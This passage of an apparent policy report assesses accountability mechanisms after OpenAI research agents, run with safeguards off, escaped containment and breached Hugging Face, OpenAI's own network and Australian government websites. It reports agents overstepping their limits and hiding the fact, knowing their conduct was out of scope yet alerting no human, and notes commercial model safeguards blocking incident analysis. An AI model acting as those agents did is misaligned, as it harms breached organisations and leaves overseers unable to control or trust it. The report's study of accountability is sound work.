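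### How each form of accountability performed

| Mechanism | What it did | What it failed to do | What is not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Gave LASST grounds for a lawsuit | Get compensation for the victims through the courts | Whether LASST can sue and prove knowledge |
| Supply chain records | Let the two companies match stolen credentials | Reveal the agents' owner while the attack was going on | How a court would divide responsibility |
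| Assurance | Produced an outside report on the agents' behaviour | Catch the problem before the break-in | What OpenAI has left out of its account |
| Insurance | Nothing that either company has described | Prompt OpenAI to monitor these tests | Whether any policy covers the losses |
| Redress | Produced repairs, records and an apology to Australia | Notify Australia promptly | Whether Hugging Face gets what it asked for |
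| Sanctions | Led states to demand evidence | Deter the decisions of June and July | Whether any investigation ends in a penalty |

Several other parties contributed to the break-in. The software that let the agents out had flaws that its maker didn't know about, Hugging Face's systems had flaws too, and some of its users had left their credentials in public. A court might therefore reduce OpenAI's share of the damages. But OpenAI was probably the party that could have prevented the break-in most easily, since stopping one test would have prevented the whole chain of events.

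OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack, but safeguards on commercial AI models unexpectedly hindered Hugging Face's investigation. When investigators tried to use these models to analyse records of the attack, the safeguards blocked them because the records contained real attack commands. The investigators had to use an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

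Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their report on the same day that OpenAI published its own. According to LASST's complaint, the outside researchers found that some agents knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical" and did not try to alert a human. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them investigate, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's account still leaves important matters undisclosed. OpenAI also says that the security company CrowdStrike worked on the investigation as an expert assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. As with other breaches that lawyers investigate, victims and insurers may never see some of what CrowdStrike learned.

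Insurance could still lead to a lawsuit that Hugging Face doesn't want. If a cyber insurer paid Hugging Face for the damage, it could normally sue OpenAI to get the money back, and it would have less reason than Hugging Face to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Nobody has said publicly whether Hugging Face has cyber insurance that covers the damage.

OpenAI shut down the research model, paused some training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. These steps were expensive, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. But the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own network, and several states were already asking questions, so even a company that cared nothing about Hugging Face would have had good reason to stop.

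The way OpenAI told victims is more revealing. It admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of discovering the connection, but by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI would probably have had to admit it soon anyway. The Australian government, by contrast, apparently had no idea that its websites had been breached. OpenAI discovered those breaches in August and reported them in September through a general email address (Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials had waited almost three months to hear about them (Smalley and Greig (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

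OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the Australian breaches at all, since it could perhaps have kept them secret, but it took too long to do so. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breaches and its handling of them, and promises to work with the government on how AI developers should disclose such incidents. A better test of that apology will be how quickly OpenAI reports the next break-in that nobody else has noticed.
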